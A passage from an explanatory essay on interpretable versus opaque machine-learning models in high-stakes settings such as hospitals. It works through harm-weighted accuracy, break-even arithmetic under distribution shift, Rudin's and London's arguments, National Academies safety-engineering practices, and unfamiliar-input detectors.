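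Rudin similarly criticizes a well-known diagram from the US defense research agency DARPA, in which accuracy falls smoothly as models become easier to explain. The diagram has no units on its axes and is not based on data. She also questions whether it is fair to compare a decision tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018.

Published comparisons may be biased in both directions, because researchers who invent a neural network or a GAM have a reason to report the datasets on which it wins. The review by Doohan and colleagues covers enough papers to average out some of this bias, but it can only include published results.

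### From accuracy to harm

Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but their consequences can differ greatly. For example, two models might each screen 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are ill. Model A misses 10 ill patients and raises 50 false alarms, so its accuracy is 94%. Model B misses 30 and raises 20 false alarms, so its accuracy is 95%. If missing an ill patient is 30 times as bad as a false alarm, the total harm is 10 × 30 + 50 = 350 for model A and 30 × 30 + 20 = 920 for model B, so the more accurate model does over twice as much harm.

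A one-point difference in accuracy or AUC doesn't show which model is safer. To find out, a hospital would have to compare the mistakes each model makes at the threshold where doctors would act on its prediction. Benchmark scores can't replace this comparison because they don't measure the consequences of mistakes at that hospital.

The comparison also has to include conditions that differ from the training data. In another invented example, a hospital chooses between two models that detect a disease and raise the same number of false alarms.

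| | Ill patients detected, normal conditions | Ill patients detected, under shift |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque model | 90% | 60% |
| Transparent model | 88% | 80% |

Let p be the chance that conditions shift. The transparent model detects more ill patients on average if

$$88(1-p)+80p>90(1-p)+60p$$

This simplifies to 22p > 2, so the transparent model is better when the chance of a shift exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%. If the hospital treats 1,000 ill patients a year and conditions are abnormal in one year out of 11, each model misses 1,400 patients over those 11 years.

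If the opaque model leads by g in normal conditions and the transparent model leads by s under shift, the break-even chance of shift is g/(g + s), as long as both leads are positive. The next table keeps the opaque model's figures and the transparent model's 88%, and varies only the transparent model's accuracy under shift.

| Transparent model under shift | Its lead over the opaque model | It is better if the chance of a shift exceeds |
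|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 points | 1 in 11 |
| 70% | 10 points | 1 in 6 |
| 62% | 2 points | 1 in 2 |
| 60% | none | never better |
| 58% | −2 points | never better |

If the transparent model has no advantage under shift, there is no reason to accept its lower accuracy, however likely a shift is. If it kept that advantage but detected only 80% in normal conditions, the chance of a shift would have to be higher, above 1 in 3, to justify using it.

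A hospital may have no idea how likely a shift is. Under Varshney and Alemzadeh's definition, safety means reducing this kind of uncertainty as well as the expected harm. Without a probability, the hospital can compare the most it could lose with each choice. It would lose at most 2 points by choosing the transparent model over the opaque one, but could lose 20 by doing the reverse. A cautious hospital would therefore choose the transparent model even if it thought a shift unlikely. This reasoning also depends on the transparent model's 20-point lead, and without it a cautious hospital would choose the opaque model.

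The earlier evidence about shifts gives no general reason to expect such a lead, but Dimitriadis and colleagues provide some direct evidence in favor of GAMs. They removed a region from the middle of each dataset, trained their GAM and LightGBM on the rest, and tested both on the missing region. They measured fit with R², where 1 is perfect. The GAM's R² fell less than LightGBM's on 18 of 22 datasets. The average difference was 0.247, but two datasets account for more than half of the total, and the median was about 0.12.

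The researchers deliberately chose regions that were hard to predict, and none of the tests involved a spurious pattern that stopped holding. Their statistical test also compares how much each model's performance dropped from its own starting point, whereas the break-even calculation needs each model's performance after the shift. The experiment makes it more plausible that smooth additive models have an advantage when data are missing from part of the input range, but it cannot provide the 80% and 60% figures for a hospital.

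### Rudin's rule and London's objection

In addition to accuracy, Rudin cites failures that outsiders could not investigate as a reason to use transparent models in high-stakes decisions. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google displayed air-quality ratings from BreezoMeter, whose proprietary model rated the air as good while people were reporting that ash covered their cars. Rudin says the government's free air-quality index would have been reliable, and that the public will never find out why the model was so wrong. The case shows how badly an opaque model can fail in unusual conditions, though nobody tested whether a transparent model trained on the same data would have done better.

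The philosopher Alex John London argued in the Hastings Center Report in 2019 that carefully validated accuracy may matter more than an explanation, because medical knowledge of causes is often incomplete or wrong. He pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin long before anyone knew how it worked, and that they still use lithium without fully understanding its effect. They had good evidence that these drugs helped patients. If regulators insist on explanations, patients may get a less accurate diagnosis.

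Rudin would first answer that such a choice is rare. The FICO results support her on that dataset, but the TabArena results suggest that the choice is more common now than when she wrote. Where the opaque model is more accurate, advocates of interpretable models need a different argument.

One such argument is that researchers usually test predictive models less rigorously than drugs. They test a new drug by giving it to some patients and not to others and comparing the outcomes. They usually test a predictive model on old records, which provide much weaker evidence about what will happen when doctors act on its predictions. The rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia would have passed a test on old records. A supporter of London can reply that this calls for better trials, not simpler models. A trial in which doctors used the model could reveal the harm to patients with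 asthma even if nobody had read the rule.

But a trial covers only the hospitals and period in which it takes place. A model may depend on how one hospital records a normal heart rate, whereas aspirin has the same chemistry everywhere. Bektaş and Gönen want medical models to be interpretable and to pass tests on patients from outside the original hospital. They argue for this on principle and do not measure how many errors interpretability would prevent.

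London's point about incomplete knowledge also applies to doctors who edit a transparent model. They may remove a sound pattern because they are mistaken about causes.

### How safety engineers treat the choice

The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) deals mostly with machines such as self-driving cars and industrial robots. Its chapters on engineering practice and research needs do not recommend limiting developers to transparent functions, partly because many of these machines have to interpret camera images.

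The National Academies instead propose changes to the process around the model:

1. Engineers divide the conditions of use into scenarios, such as joining a motorway in the rain, and collect enough training data for each. They demand lower error rates where mistakes would do more harm.
2. A separate team writes its own requirements, collects its own data and tests the system in every scenario.
3. The testers look for spurious patterns. One system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background, and testers can expose this by changing the backgrounds.
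4. The model reports how uncertain it is, and engineers check that these reports match its actual error rates.
5. Separate detectors raise an alarm when an input is unfamiliar or when the system has left the conditions it was designed for. The system can then refuse to operate.

Most of these are safety reserves, safe-fail measures or procedural safeguards in Varshney and Alemzadeh's terms. They control the hazard of an opaque model without removing it.

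For the third step, the National Academies also want tools that show which features or parts of an image led to a prediction. They compare such explanations to debugging tools and warn that they take a lot of human work. Rudin partly agrees that they can help. She describes a network that had picked up on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which indicated the type of machine, and says an interpretable model "or even an explainable model" would have revealed the problem.

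The National Academies still regard opacity as a problem because it makes it hard to find out why a model performs well or badly, and therefore hard to develop useful measures of safety. They want developers to evaluate transparency, robustness and security as well as accuracy, and say that little is known about the trade-offs between these qualities. They also report that methods for mathematically verifying neural networks are orders of magnitude away from handling the networks used to interpret images. On tabular data, developers can avoid this verification problem by choosing a tree or a GAM, because an algorithm can find the most extreme predictions of these models exactly.

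Rigorous testing is not yet an adequate substitute either. The National Academies conclude that current machine-learned components fall short of the standards for safety-critical systems, because they give too little weight to rare events and cannot guarantee consistent performance. Testing can reveal failures in scenarios that engineers thought of, but it assumes that the data vary in all the ways that will matter later, which nobody can check before the system is in use.

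### What refusing to predict can achieve

A detector for unfamiliar inputs could change the earlier comparison between the two hospital models. Suppose the hospital adds one to the opaque model and passes the cases it flags to doctors, who detect 80% of ill patients. The detector flags 80% of patients under shift and, by mistake, 5% in normal conditions. The flagged patients are no easier or harder to diagnose than the others. The combined system then detects

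$$0.95\times 90\%+0.05\times 80\%=89.5\%$$

of ill patients in normal conditions, and under shift

$$0.8\times 80\%+0.2\times 60\%=76\%$$

The transparent model, at 88% and 80%, is now better only if the chance of a shift exceeds 3 in 11, or about 27%, up from 1 in 11. Adding the same detector to the transparent model would not help, because the doctors do no better than that model under shift and worse in normal conditions.

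The improvement requires doctors to examine four out of five patients themselves while the shift lasts. It also requires a good detector. If the detector flagged only 40% of patients under shift, the combined system would detect 68% of ill patients, and the break-even chance would fall to 1 in 9.

A hospital cannot be sure in advance how well the detector will work. The National Academies explain that a neural network learns only the features its training task requires, so a new kind of object may resemble familiar ones in those features. Engineers can test a detector on unfamiliar cases they have set aside, but the results predict its later performance only if future unfamiliar cases resemble the ones tested.
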